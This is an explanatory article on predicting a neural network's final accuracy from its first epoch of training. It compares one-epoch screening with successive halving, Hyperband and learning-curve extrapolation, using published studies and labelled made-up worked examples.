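# Predicting a model's final test performance from its first epoch of training

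## What an early prediction is and how its accuracy is measured

Early performance prediction means estimating how well a neural network will do at the end of training from measurements taken near the start. Its purpose is to save computing time. A search over network designs or training settings may involve hundreds or thousands of candidates, and fully training just one can take hours or days. Researchers therefore often train every candidate briefly, drop most of them, and use the remaining computing time on the few that look best. The shortest natural trial is one pass through the training data. *Resource-Efficient Iterative LLM-Based NAS with Feedback Memory* (2026), for example, searches for network designs using accuracy after that single pass as its main measure of a design's quality.

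### Training runs and learning curves

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each computed to reduce the network's error (the loss) on a small batch of examples. An epoch is one full pass over the training data. With 25,000 training images and batches of 256, one epoch takes 98 steps.

Researchers divide their data into three parts. The network learns from the training data. Researchers compare candidates on the validation data, which the network does not learn from. They leave the test data unused until the end, because picking the candidate with the highest test score would make that candidate look better than it is. In *NAS-Bench-201*, Dong and Yang (2020) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. To choose between designs, they split its 50,000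 training images equally between training and validation and kept the other 10,000 images for testing.

Hyperparameters are the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the batch size, the number of layers and the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. A configuration is one complete set of these choices. Most runs also follow a learning-rate schedule, which changes the rate during training, usually by lowering it. The random seed determines the random parts of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs of the same configuration with different seeds end at slightly different accuracies.

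A learning curve plots a run's loss or accuracy against epochs or training steps. Some authors also use the term for performance against training set size. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (Mohr and van Rijn, 2022), a survey, defines the true curve as an average over random seeds and possible samples of training data. Any single run varies randomly around that average, and the variation tends to be larger early on. In *Budgeted Training*, Li, Yumer and Ramanan (2019) trained ResNet-18, a widely used image network, three times at each of several run lengths. Accuracy varied by about 0.8 points either way in two-epoch runs and by about 0.1 points in 200-epoch runs. A half-point gap between two candidates could therefore be noise after two epochs, even if a gap of that size would be real at the end of training.

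Predictions from the first epoch are mostly used for early discarding, which means ending a run because its early score looks poor beside those of other candidates, often long before its learning curve has flattened. This differs from early stopping, which ends a run because its own curve has flattened or begun to worsen.

### Final accuracy, the best candidate and failures

An early score is any number measured early in training and used to predict the final result, such as validation accuracy after one epoch, the training loss, or a statistic of the gradients (the directions in which training pushes the weights). People use such scores to predict at least three things: what accuracy a run will reach, which of several candidates will end up best, and which runs will fail, either because the loss blows up or because the network never learns anything useful. Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024)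 point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* that a prediction need not be an absolute number, since a ranking is enough to choose between candidates.

Mohr and van Rijn arrange such questions by generality. The least general is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a run will beat the best result so far. Next is the run's accuracy at a given point, and the most general is the whole learning curve. Knowing the exact final accuracy of every run would also answer the yes-or-no question, and many methods forecast a whole curve only to decide whether to continue a run. This works only if the forecast is accurate enough for the decision. A forecast that is off by four points on average is a respectable estimate of final accuracy, but it is too inaccurate to settle a choice between two candidates that will finish one point apart.

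Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, treat final accuracy and ranking as separate targets, using a slightly easier version of the ranking question, whether a run will land in the upper half of its group. They generated 23,788 short training runs with three kinds of network on two image datasets, then fitted a statistical model that predicts a run's outcome from its hyperparameters and early measurements. When they moved fitted predictors from one setting to another, they found that a predictor with a smaller error in final accuracy can rank runs less well. A predictor fitted to a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and applied to a simpler network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, missed the final accuracy by 39.9 points on average but still ordered the runs fairly well, with a rank correlation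 of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 none). Another predictor, moved from ResNet-18 to the simpler network, both on CIFAR-10, missed by only 9.4 points but had a lower rank correlation of 0.60.

Failed runs are often the easiest to spot early. Naik and colleagues tracked how consistently a run's gradients point in the same direction from batch to batch. Among ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10, this signal separated the quarter with the lowest final accuracy from the rest almost immediately, but it distinguished much less clearly among the other three quarters. *Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, similarly observes from a set of plotted curves that a few epochs are enough to tell good configurations from poor ones, while finding the best may take all 100. This is mostly because the gap in final accuracy between failed and good runs is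 much larger than the gaps among good runs. On a ten-class problem, a failed run ends near 10% accuracy and a good one may end near 90%, too large a difference for ordinary noise to hide. Two good runs may finish a point apart, and then the random seed or a small difference in learning speed is enough to put them in the wrong order.

Early scores do not always distinguish even a failed run from one that is slow to improve. The same chapter prints a log in which eight configurations all had an error of exactly 0.90 after two epochs, the rate expected from guessing among ten equally common classes. The program had to keep four of the eight, chose them by order of arrival, and by chance kept one whose error fell to 0.28 by the tenth epoch. *Predicting the success of Gradient Descent for a particular Dataset-Architecture-Initialization (DAI)* (2021) describes how a run with low early validation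 accuracy may stay low or recover, and how one with high early accuracy may decline later because it overfits, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones.

### Cut-off runs and shortened runs

"Accuracy after one epoch" can refer to two experiments. In a cut-off run, the researcher starts training on the full-length learning-rate schedule and measures accuracy after the first epoch, whether or not training continues. In a shortened run, the researcher plans to train for only one epoch and fits the whole learning-rate schedule into it. Both runs train the network on the same amount of data, but at different learning rates.

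Dong and Yang's benchmark has both kinds, though at twelve epochs rather than one. Their full schedule lasts 200 epochs and lowers the learning rate from 0.1 to 0 along a cosine curve. After twelve epochs, the rate is still above 99% of its starting value in the full runs but has reached zero in the shortened ones.

This matters because a high learning rate moves the weights quickly but also keeps them from settling. Li and colleagues found that as the learning rate falls, the gradient over the whole training set shrinks with it and nearly vanishes by the end of even a short schedule. To measure the effect on accuracy, they tried several schedules on 79 random variants of ResNet-18. After one epoch, average validation accuracy was 39% with a constant learning rate and 48% with a rate that fell linearly to zero. The constant rate is a reasonable approximation of a cut-off run, since a linear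 schedule planned for 200 epochs lowers the rate by only 0.5% in its first epoch. The schedule alone produced this nine-point difference, which is a good reason never to compare one candidate's cut-off score with another's shortened score.

Whether shortened runs also give better rankings seems to depend on how short they are. Dong and Yang correlated early validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 with validation accuracy after full training, across the 15,625 network designs in their benchmark:

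| Run | Score read at epoch | Correlation with full result |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened, 12 epochs planned | 12 | 0.911 |
| Cut-off, 200 epochs planned | 12 | 0.752 |
| Cut-off, 200 epochs planned | 100 | 0.794 |
| Cut-off, 200 epochs planned | 150 | 0.896 |

A twelve-epoch run with its own schedule was a better guide than 150 epochs of the long schedule. But Li and colleagues found no advantage at one epoch. Kendall's coefficient, a measure of rank agreement defined below, was 0.34 when the learning rate decayed linearly and 0.35 when it stayed constant. At ten epochs, the coefficient was 0.74 with decay and 0.67 without. The case for shortened runs is therefore good at around ten epochs but weak at one, where their higher accuracy did not produce a better ranking. Cut-off runs also have the practical advantage that the researcher can let the promising ones continue, whereas a shortened run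 has finished its schedule and normally has to start again.

### Measures of agreement

For n runs, yᵢ is the final result of run i, ŷᵢ is the prediction of that result, and ȳ is the average of all the final results. Most of the formulas below appear in the survey *Efficient Evaluation Methods for Neural Architecture Search* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023).

Two measures apply to forecasts of the final number itself. Mean absolute error is the average size of the miss, |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|, in accuracy points. R², the coefficient of determination, compares the squared misses with those of a crude forecast that gives every run the average result:

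R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

A perfect forecast has an R² of 1. A forecast no more accurate than always predicting the models' average final test performance has an R² of 0, and a less accurate one has a negative R².

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the early scores and the final results follow a straight line. With xᵢ for the early score and x̄ for its average,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

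The correlation between early scores and final results runs from −1 to 1 and ignores constant offsets and differences of scale, so if every model's early score is exactly 30 points below its final result, the correlation is still 1.

Rank correlations go further and ignore everything except order. Spearman's coefficient replaces each value by its rank. If dᵢ is the difference between a run's early rank and its final rank, and no two runs tie, then

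ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's coefficient, τ, is the share of all pairs of runs that the early score puts in the right order minus the share that it puts in the wrong order. Pairwise accuracy, which some papers call decision accuracy, is the share in the right order. Without ties it equals (τ + 1)/2, so tossing a coin for each pair would give about 0.5. Li and colleagues report one-epoch Kendall values of 0.27 to 0.35 across four schedules, which correspond to getting between 64% and 67% of pairs right.

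Squaring Pearson's correlation gives the R² of the best straight line through the points. *Resource-Efficient Iterative LLM-Based NAS with Feedback Memory* squares Spearman coefficients of up to 0.82, obtained by scoring untrained networks, and concludes that such scores leave at least a third of the variance in final accuracy unexplained. But a squared Spearman coefficient describes variance in the ranks, so the share of variance in accuracy could be higher or lower.

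Unlike the measures above, regret directly measures how much final performance is lost through a bad choice. It is the final result of the best candidate minus the final result of the candidate with the best early score. When the researcher keeps several candidates and trains them all to the end, regret is the gap between the best of all the candidates and the best of those kept. Egele and colleagues keep several as a precaution, fully training the top three after the brief trial. Song and colleagues list two related measures that use ranks: the best true rank among the K candidates with the best early scores, and the share of the true top K that appears in the predicted top K.

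### Five runs, worked through

The following made-up example has five runs, with accuracy in percent.

| Run | After one epoch | Final | Early rank | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 88 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 58 | 91 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 50 | 90 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 40 | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The early scores are poor forecasts if taken literally, because networks improve after their first epoch. They miss by 28, 33, 40, 40 and 0 points, a mean absolute error of 28.2. Their R² is −0.05, slightly worse than predicting the average for every run. Fitting a straight line to the five runs and using it to make the forecasts raises R² to 0.91 and cuts the mean absolute error to 8.7 points. This overstates the method's accuracy, because the line is tested on the same runs it was fitted to. Even with an R² of 0.91, an average error of 8.7 points is too large to tell apart the top three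 runs, which finish within three points of one another.

Pearson's correlation is 0.95. For Spearman's coefficient, the rank differences are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. Of the ten pairs, the early score orders eight correctly and wrongly places A over B and A over C, so pairwise accuracy is 0.8 and Kendall's coefficient is 0.6.

Now take away the weakest runs and calculate again:

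| Runs included | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Without E | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| A, B and C only | −0.37 | −0.50 | −0.33 | 0.33 |

Among the three best runs, the early order is closer to backwards than to correct. Three runs are too few to conclude that the early score is misleading, since a random order would give a Spearman coefficient of −0.5 or lower half the time. But there is also no sign that the score can rank the best runs, and the Pearson correlation of 0.95 for all five runs hides this. Most of that correlation comes from run E, which contributes about 77% of the sum in the numerator of Pearson's formula.

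Regret, the accuracy lost by not choosing the best run, is a more practical measure. Choosing A, the early leader, yields 88% when 91% was available, so the regret is 3 points. Fully training A and B and keeping the better one reduces the regret to zero, because B is the best run of all. Whether a gain of 3 points justifies a second full training run depends on the project.

A few very poor runs can also inflate the correlations without making the early score any better at ranking the good runs. If the table included four more very poor runs, scoring 9, 8, 7 and 6 after one epoch and finishing with those same scores, Spearman's coefficient would rise from 0.70 to 0.95 and pairwise accuracy from 0.80 to 0.94. But the early score would be no better at choosing among A, B and C, and picking the early leader would still give a final score 3 points below the best.

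Published figures also depend on which runs are counted. Li and colleagues began with 100 random architectures, found that 21 could not be trained, and removed them before calculating anything. With straight-line decay, the one-epoch score then put about 67% of pairs in the right order. If they had kept the 21, and the early score had placed each of them below every trainable architecture, the figure would have been about 79% (leaving out pairs of two untrainable architectures), even though the ranking of the trainable architectures would have been no better.

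Naik and colleagues kept their failed runs in the data and deliberately sampled many configurations near the border between success and failure. About 35% of their completed ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10 finished below 45% accuracy. In that setting, their predictor reached a Spearman coefficient of 0.97 after one epoch. A predictor that separated the failures perfectly but ordered the runs at random within each group would score about 0.68. Theirs scored well above that, so it must also have captured much of the order within the groups. It could still be poor at choosing between the best few runs, because they make up too small a share of the total to affect the coefficient much.

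## Screening many configurations after one epoch

The most direct way to use an early score is to train every candidate for one epoch, then finish training only the few with the best validation scores. Egele and colleagues call this rule 1-Epoch. In the general form, i-Epoch, every candidate first trains for i epochs. In their 2024 study, 1-Epoch usually found a network about as good as those from more elaborate methods, and used far less computing. But they tested only fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, and results for image networks are less favourable.

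### The procedure and its cost

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of candidates, for example 200 random configurations.
2. Train each one for a single epoch and measure its validation score.
3. Keep the candidates with the best scores, for example the top three.
4. Train these finalists to the end and return the best.

With n candidates, i epochs for each, k finalists and E epochs in a full run, the total cost in epochs is

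n × i + k × E

Training 200 candidates for one epoch each and three finalists for 100 epochs each takes 200 × 1 + 3 × 100 = 500 epochs. Training all 200 candidates to the end would take 20,000 epochs, 40 times as many. In this calculation, the finalists restart from scratch, as they did in the 2024 study. Letting them continue from their first epoch would save only three epochs.

The three finalists account for 300 of the 500 epochs, and each additional candidate adds only one. Screening 1,000 candidates instead of 200 would raise the total to 1,300 epochs. The same total would allow five-epoch trials of 200 candidates, or one-epoch trials of 200 candidates with eleven finalists instead of three. Keeping more finalists is probably better if the best candidates tend to rank just below the top three after one epoch. Longer trials make more sense if good candidates need several epochs to stand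 out. Egele and colleagues varied the length of the trials but always kept three finalists, so their results don't show which option is better.

### Successive halving and Hyperband

The main alternative, successive halving, trains the candidates in several rounds, each longer than the last, and keeps only the best fraction after each round. In a common version, each round keeps the best half and doubles the training budget per candidate, so every round uses about the same total compute.

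*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) illustrates the method with 81 candidates and a reduction factor of 3, which means that a third of the candidates survive each round. If the first round lasts one epoch and survivors continue from where they stopped, the costs are as follows:

| Candidates still training | Trained up to epoch | Epochs used in this round |
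|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 27 | 3 | 54 |
| 9 | 9 | 54 |
| 3 | 27 | 54 |
| 1 | 81 | 54 |

Successive halving uses 297 epochs in total. The one-epoch rule would use a similar number, 81 + 3 × 80 = 321, if applied to the same 81 candidates with three finalists that also continue from their first epoch. After one epoch, the best candidate has to be in the top three of 81 to survive the one-epoch rule, but only in the top third to survive the first cut of successive halving, though it must then survive three more cuts.

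Both methods rely on the assumption that a discarded candidate would not have overtaken the survivors later. Learning curves can cross without harm as long as the eventual winner is never below the cut when the program decides which candidates to discard. But both methods may discard a candidate that starts slowly and would have finished first. Researchers call this preference for fast starters short-horizon bias.

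Successive halving normally needs the whole set of candidates at the start. Egele and colleagues used a version that takes one candidate at a time. At a few epochs, spaced further and further apart, it compares the candidate's score with those of earlier candidates at the same epoch. Training continues only if the score is in the top half for a reduction factor of 2, or the top quarter for a factor of 4. The first few candidates are compared with few others, so a weak one may continue training.

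How severe the first cut should be depends on how well early scores match final results, which researchers often don't know in advance. Hyperband therefore runs successive halving several times, each with a different number of candidates and initial number of epochs. *A Systematic Study on Early Stopping Metrics in HPO* (hyperparameter optimization) by Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gives the rule for dividing up the candidates. With a maximum of 81 epochs and a reduction factor of 3, the five runs start by training 81 candidates for one epoch, 34 for three, 15 for nine, 8 for 27 and 5 for the full 81. The last five candidates train to the end whatever their early scores, so a misleading first epoch can't eliminate them. If early scores are reliable, most of this extra training is wasted.

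*Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) describes another form of successive halving, which keeps the candidates with the best predicted final scores. A configuration that starts slowly can therefore be kept if its curve suggests a strong finish.

### The 2023 study

*Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Egelé, Guyon and colleagues, 2023) compared the one-epoch rule with successive halving, Hyperband, curve extrapolation and full training. Curve extrapolation predicts where a learning curve will end and stops the run if the predicted result is poor. The paper's main test case was Naval Propulsion, a prediction task with about 12,000 examples. Each method examined 200 random configurations. All the methods ended with similar test errors, but the one-epoch rule used 500 epochs, successive halving about four times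 as many, and Hyperband slightly more than successive halving.

They reported similar results across four benchmarks, which are public collections of stored learning curves. The evidence is weak for two of these, YAHPO-Gym and JAHS-Bench-201. For those two, they reported no search and inferred that the one-epoch rule would do well from plots of how the ranking of configurations changed during training. Both benchmarks also generate their curves with a statistical model instead of recording real training runs. The 2024 paper notes that this makes the curves smoother, which probably makes early scores look more reliable than they are.

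An appendix reports full searches on 35 tasks from LCBench, a benchmark of fully connected networks trained for 50 epochs on tabular data (data in rows and columns, like a spreadsheet). These results are less favourable to the one-epoch rule than the main example. Six of the tasks show the range. The figures are test cross-entropy, a loss that is lower when the network gives more probability to the right answer:

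| Task | One epoch, three finalists | Successive halving | Full training of all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.61 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Phoneme | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Connect-4 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Car | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Segment | 1.49 | 1.43 | 1.38 |

To two decimal places, the one-epoch rule matched full training on seven of the 35 tasks and did worse on the other 28. Successive halving matched full training on 22. Its loss was lower than the one-epoch rule's on 26 tasks, higher on one and the same on eight.

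Many of these differences are tiny. On 16 tasks, the one-epoch rule came within 0.01 of full training, and Egelé and colleagues describe the results as close in general. The one-epoch rule used about a twenty-ninth of the epochs of full training. Successive halving used a little over twice as many, roughly a twelfth of full training, but on these tasks it usually produced a slightly better network, and sometimes a clearly better one.

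### The 2024 study

For the larger study, Egele and colleagues used 17 tasks, all with real curves of 100 epochs. Four, from a benchmark called HPOBench, were regression tasks, in which the network predicts a number. The other 13 were classification tasks, mostly on tabular data, such as predicting whether a bank's customer will accept an offer. One of these used MNIST, which consists of small images of handwritten digits. The study left out the two benchmarks with modelled curves, and also LCBench, partly because its curves last only 50 epochs.

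The configurations for each classification task were 1,000 random draws from a space of 17 hyperparameters. Training them all in advance took about an hour on 400 graphics processors, and about 850 runs per task finished without a numerical failure. Each one-epoch score is the first point on a run's 100-epoch curve, so it describes a 100-epoch run cut off early rather than a run designed to last one epoch.

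Storing the curves let the researchers replay the same search under different rules. In each repetition, they ran every method on the same random sequence of 200 configurations, and the method determined when to stop training each one. The program then trained the top three to the end, if they had not already finished, and returned the best. The researchers averaged the results of ten repetitions, each with a different random sequence, and measured the uncertainty of the average. To compare tasks, they divided each network's error by the error of a constant guess, which always gives the average value or the most common class. A result of 1 means the network is no better than the constant guess, and 0 means it makes no errors.

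They tested two kinds of curve extrapolation, one that fits a formula to the early part of the curve and one that uses a neural network trained in advance on artificial curves. They left out Hyperband because it runs several versions of successive halving and so must use more compute than the best single version.

Each method has a setting that controls how readily it discards candidates, such as the reduction factor in successive halving or the number of epochs in i-Epoch. Egele and colleagues ran every method at several settings and plotted total epochs against final error. A method's Pareto front is the set of its settings that none of its other settings beats on both total epochs and error. The hypervolume is the area between this front and a fixed point with many epochs and high error, so a larger area means better results, a wider range of total epochs, or both. Egele and colleagues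 measured this area on logarithmic scales and divided it by the area for all the methods combined. A method that matched the best result at every number of total epochs would score 1.

| Method | Settings tried | Average rank over 17 tasks | Median relative hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant number of epochs (i-Epoch) | 100 | 1.125 | 0.970 |
| Successive halving | 8 | 2.029 | 0.866 |
| Extrapolation with a fitted formula | 5 | 2.846 | 0.743 |
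| Extrapolation with a pretrained network | 5 | 4.000 | 0.205 |

Training for a constant number of epochs gave the largest hypervolume on every task except Parkinson's Telemonitoring, where successive halving scored 0.930 against 0.880. The average ranks are as printed, and differ slightly from those calculated from the hypervolumes in the same table (1.06, 2.18, 2.76 and 4.00), but the order of the methods is the same.

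The extrapolation methods did poorly partly because their settings made little difference. A user can set the program to stop a run once the predicted probability that the run will end up worse than the best so far reaches either 95% or 50%. Both thresholds used about the same number of epochs, which suggests that the forecasts were overconfident. The fitted formula usually needed about a tenth of the epochs of full training, but on some tasks it returned a slightly worse network even at the 95% threshold. The pretrained network saved almost no epochs on most tasks. On five tasks, including MNIST and Protein Structure, the one-epoch rule needed only about half as many epochs as the fitted formula and lost little or no accuracy.

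Egele and colleagues found that the one-epoch rule led to statistically significant losses in final performance on at least four of the 13 classification tasks. They identify these tasks by their position in a grid of plots. If the plots follow the order of the paper's list of datasets, three of the tasks are Bank Marketing, Chess End-Game and Multiple Features (Fourier), a set of handwritten digits described by numerical features. The fourth is probably Steel Plates Faults, but the list and the text give different orders at that point. With only ten repetitions per task, they could also have missed smaller losses on the other tasks.

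### Why one epoch was often enough

To explain the result, the researchers plotted 500 learning curves for each task and coloured them by final rank. On every task, some of the configurations that finished among the best were already among the best at the start. The one-epoch rule can therefore return a good network even if it ranks most of the candidates wrongly and discards the one that would have finished best, as long as one of its three finalists ends up close to the top.

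The plots also showed that many configurations failed, meaning they did worse than a constant guess. About a third failed on one regression task, and about 80% failed on three classification tasks. Removing failures can alone account for much of the rule's success. Suppose that 160 of 200 candidates are failures, and that the one-epoch score removes all of them but ranks the other 40 at random. The best of the three finalists will then rank about tenth out of 200 on average, whereas the best of three random picks from all 200 would rank about 50th. Tenth place is good enough if the top ten candidates perform almost equally well.

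If they do not, removing the failures leaves a real loss. The one-epoch rule lost significantly on Chess End-Game and Multiple Features (Fourier), which seem to be two of the three tasks with about 80% failures. Most of the candidates on these tasks were easy to reject, but the rule apparently still chose poorly among the rest.

The 2023 study found a similar pattern on Naval Propulsion. Good and bad configurations separated in the first epoch, but the ranking of the good ones kept changing until about the fifth.

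### How far the result extends

The hypervolume comparison favours i-Epoch because the researchers tried it at 100 settings and the other methods at five or eight. Trying more settings can enlarge a method's hypervolume but never shrink it, because a poor setting stays off the Pareto front. With 100 noisy averages, some points will also reach the front by luck, and a logarithmic scale magnifies small differences when errors are close to zero. Egele and colleagues acknowledge that a wider range of settings might have helped the other methods. A fairer test would give every method the same number of settings, or compare their errors at equal compute.

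This objection weakens the claim that a constant number of epochs is the best policy at every budget. It matters less for the one-epoch rule, because that rule is a single setting and the researchers also compared it directly with the other methods.

A second concern is that the one-epoch rule's success may partly depend on the breadth of the search. In the classification tasks, learning rates ran from 0.00001 to 10, networks had up to 20 layers, and one option was to start with every weight at zero. Many configurations in such a space cannot work. Someone refining a recipe that already works will have far fewer failures to remove and will mostly choose between good candidates, for which early scores are least reliable. LCBench has narrower ranges, with learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1 and at most five layers, and there the rule was usually a little worse than successive halving. But the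 rule did well on the four regression tasks, which also had fairly narrow ranges, so breadth is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The number of updates in an epoch also varies with the dataset and batch size. The smallest dataset in the 2024 study, Blood Transfusion, has 748 examples, about 600 of them for training. One epoch is only two steps with batches of 512, the largest size in the search, and about 600 with batches of one. On MNIST, the same two batch sizes give about 110 and 56,000 steps. A configuration with small batches therefore gets many more updates before its first score, which probably gives it an early advantage. Its epoch may also take much longer to run, so cutting the number of epochs by a factor of 40 may not cut the hours by the same factor.

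The most serious limit is that all 17 tasks used fully connected networks. *PASHA* (2022) offers a comparison on larger problems. PASHA is a form of successive halving that begins with short runs and extends the maximum length as the search proceeds. Its paper includes a one-epoch baseline on three image datasets from Dong and Yang's benchmark, NAS-Bench-201, and on two larger tuning tasks, one in translation (WMT) and one in image recognition (ImageNet):

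| Task | One-epoch accuracy, % | PASHA accuracy, % | Hours, one epoch | Hours, PASHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.30 ± 0.61 | 93.57 ± 0.75 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.57 ± 5.53 | 71.84 ± 1.41 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| ImageNet-16-120 | 41.42 ± 4.98 | 45.13 ± 1.51 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| WMT | 62.36 ± 1.40 | 62.04 ± 2.05 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 63.40 ± 9.91 | 73.37 ± 2.71 | 1.1 | 3.8 |

One epoch was enough on CIFAR-10 and WMT. On the other three tasks, it lost about 4 to 10 points on average, and its results varied much more between repetitions. Baselines of two, three and five epochs usually came closer to PASHA but still fell well short. Egelé and colleagues cite this work as the only earlier study with a similar baseline and describe its results as similar to their own, but that is true for only two of the five tasks.

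The comparison may somewhat understate how well the one-epoch rule can perform. The baseline's search apparently trained no candidate beyond its first epoch, so it probably did not train the top three further and choose the best of them. Doing so might have recovered some of the lost performance, especially in the repetitions where the leader after one epoch turned out badly.

Guan and colleagues offer a likely reason for the difference between small and large problems. They studied successive halving and Hyperband, though not the one-epoch rule, on nine tasks with 1,000 repetitions for each setting. In LCBench and HPOBench, the losses of different configurations differed clearly from the start, while in NAS-Bench-201 they started close together and separated much later. They conclude that early discarding works better on lightweight tasks. Nearly all the tasks in the 2024 study were lightweight.

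The two groups also disagree about what unstable curves indicate. Egele and colleagues found that the best configurations had smoother curves than the worst, and took this to justify discarding candidates early. Guan and colleagues found that on image tasks, larger networks tended to fluctuate more in the first five epochs but ended with lower test loss. Both findings could be true if failing runs are erratic throughout training and large networks are erratic only at first. For image networks, however, a bad score after one epoch may be a temporary dip in a strong candidate's curve.

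Ranking candidates by training loss instead of validation loss may improve the final choice. Guan and colleagues compared the two as ways to decide which candidates to discard. On NAS-Bench-201, using training loss raised the test accuracy of the final choice by 0.72 points on average. They attribute this to training loss being more stable, and to early validation loss, which tends to favour small networks that learn quickly but have less room to improve. On LCBench, training loss was better when the maximum budget was 15 epochs or less, and validation loss was better at 30 or more. These searches discarded candidates at several points in training, so the result may not carry over exactly to a single decision after one epoch. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also raises training loss, so training loss is a poor way to compare candidates that use different amounts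 of dropout.

Training each candidate with several random seeds is a more expensive remedy. Guan and colleagues treat early scores as normally distributed. In a simplified form of their model, the chance of preferring the worse of two candidates is

P = 1 − Φ(Δ / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / m))

where Δ is the true gap between their average early scores, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of single runs, m is the number of seeds and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap is 0.5 points and each standard deviation is 0.8, the chance of an error is about 33% with one seed and 22% with three. In their experiments, averaging three seeds improved the final choice in nearly every setting.

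For 200 candidates, two extra seeds would add 400 epochs of training to the one-epoch rule, as much as four more finalists. The extra finalists may be the better use of those epochs when curves often cross. More seeds make the early ranking more accurate, but if the eventual winner really is behind after one epoch, it will still be ranked too low. A full run of that candidate would show how good it is.

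Egele and colleagues suggest using the loss on each batch during the first epoch, which takes less compute to obtain. These losses form a short learning curve that a program could extrapolate to make a better decision at the end of the epoch or to stop a poor run before the epoch ends. They expect the most benefit for large language models, where a single epoch can take many hours.

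## Extending a learning curve from its first points

Extrapolating learning curves can keep a model that improves slowly at first and that screening after one epoch would discard. But the first few points of a curve are consistent with many different final results, so methods that work from short curves need extra information. This can come from assumptions about the usual shape of learning curves, from other training runs, or from the network's architecture.

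### Fitting formulas to a curve

Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015), in *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, developed a method on which much later work builds. They wanted a program to do what experienced researchers do by eye, which is to look at the start of a curve and give up on a run that is going nowhere. The program works as follows:

1. It measures validation accuracy at regular intervals, two or ten times per epoch depending on the network.
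2. It describes the curve as a weighted mix of 11 formulas, most of which rise and then level off.
3. It draws many sets of values for the weights and the formulas' parameters, favouring sets that pass close to the observed points. Each set gives one plausible continuation of the curve.
4. From these continuations, it calculates the probability that the run will end above the best accuracy found so far. If this is below 5%, it stops the run.

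One of the 11 formulas is a power law with an asymptote:

y(t) = c − a·t^(−α)

Here y(t) is the accuracy after t epochs, and the asymptote c is the accuracy that the curve approaches as training continues. The parameter a is the gap between c and the accuracy after the first epoch, and α controls how quickly that gap closes. Halving the gap takes twice as many epochs when α = 1 and four times as many when α = 0.5.

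No single formula fits all learning curves. Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2014) first tried weighting each formula by its probability of being correct, but this often put too much weight on one imperfect formula. Their 2015 version mixes the formulas instead, and accepts only mixtures whose curves end higher than they start.

The method roughly halved search time. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, searches over 100 fully connected networks took 18 hours on average instead of 40, and found equally good networks. On MNIST, a search reached 1% error in about 60% of the usual time.

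However, the program did not check whether to stop a run until after 30 epochs, when it had 60 or 300 accuracy readings. It needed many readings because the full mixture has 48 unknown numbers: 36 parameters in the formulas, 11 weights and the noise level. Wistuba and Pedapati (2020) tried the method on shorter curves in *Learning to Rank Learning Curves*, but its forecasts were too low and it stopped every run after a few epochs. They went back to the 30-epoch minimum, which means the method can skip at most 70% of a 100-epoch run.

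### Why one epoch is not enough

The following made-up example has three runs that follow the power law exactly, with accuracy in percent.

| Run | c | a | α | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 20 | 1 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 69.8 |
| B | 95 | 45 | 0.363 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 64.8 | 86.5 |
| C | 95 | 45 | 1 | 50.0 | 72.5 | 80.0 | 94.6 |

After one epoch, the runs have identical scores. A single score of 50% is compatible with any asymptote above 50%, because a can always be chosen to account for the difference. The score also gives no information about α.

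The second epoch separates run C from the other two. Runs A and B still match, although they will finish almost 17 points apart. Every asymptote above 60% is still possible, each with its own value of α.

The third epoch separates A from B, but only by 1.5 points. Three exact readings would be enough to solve for the three unknowns, c, a and α, but real readings are not exact. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, accuracy in two-epoch runs varied by about 0.8 points either way. If run A's third reading came out 0.8 points too high, solving the equations would give a forecast of 76.9% at epoch 100 instead of 69.8%.

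More readings would average out some of this noise, but only if the formula is right. For example, a later drop in the learning rate can make accuracy jump, and a formula fitted to the first three epochs would not predict that.

### A prior over curve shapes

A prior describes which curves are likely before any of the run's data is seen. Domhan and colleagues used a weak prior, which ruled out falling curves but placed few other limits on the curve. *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues, 2023) used a more specific prior and applied it much faster.

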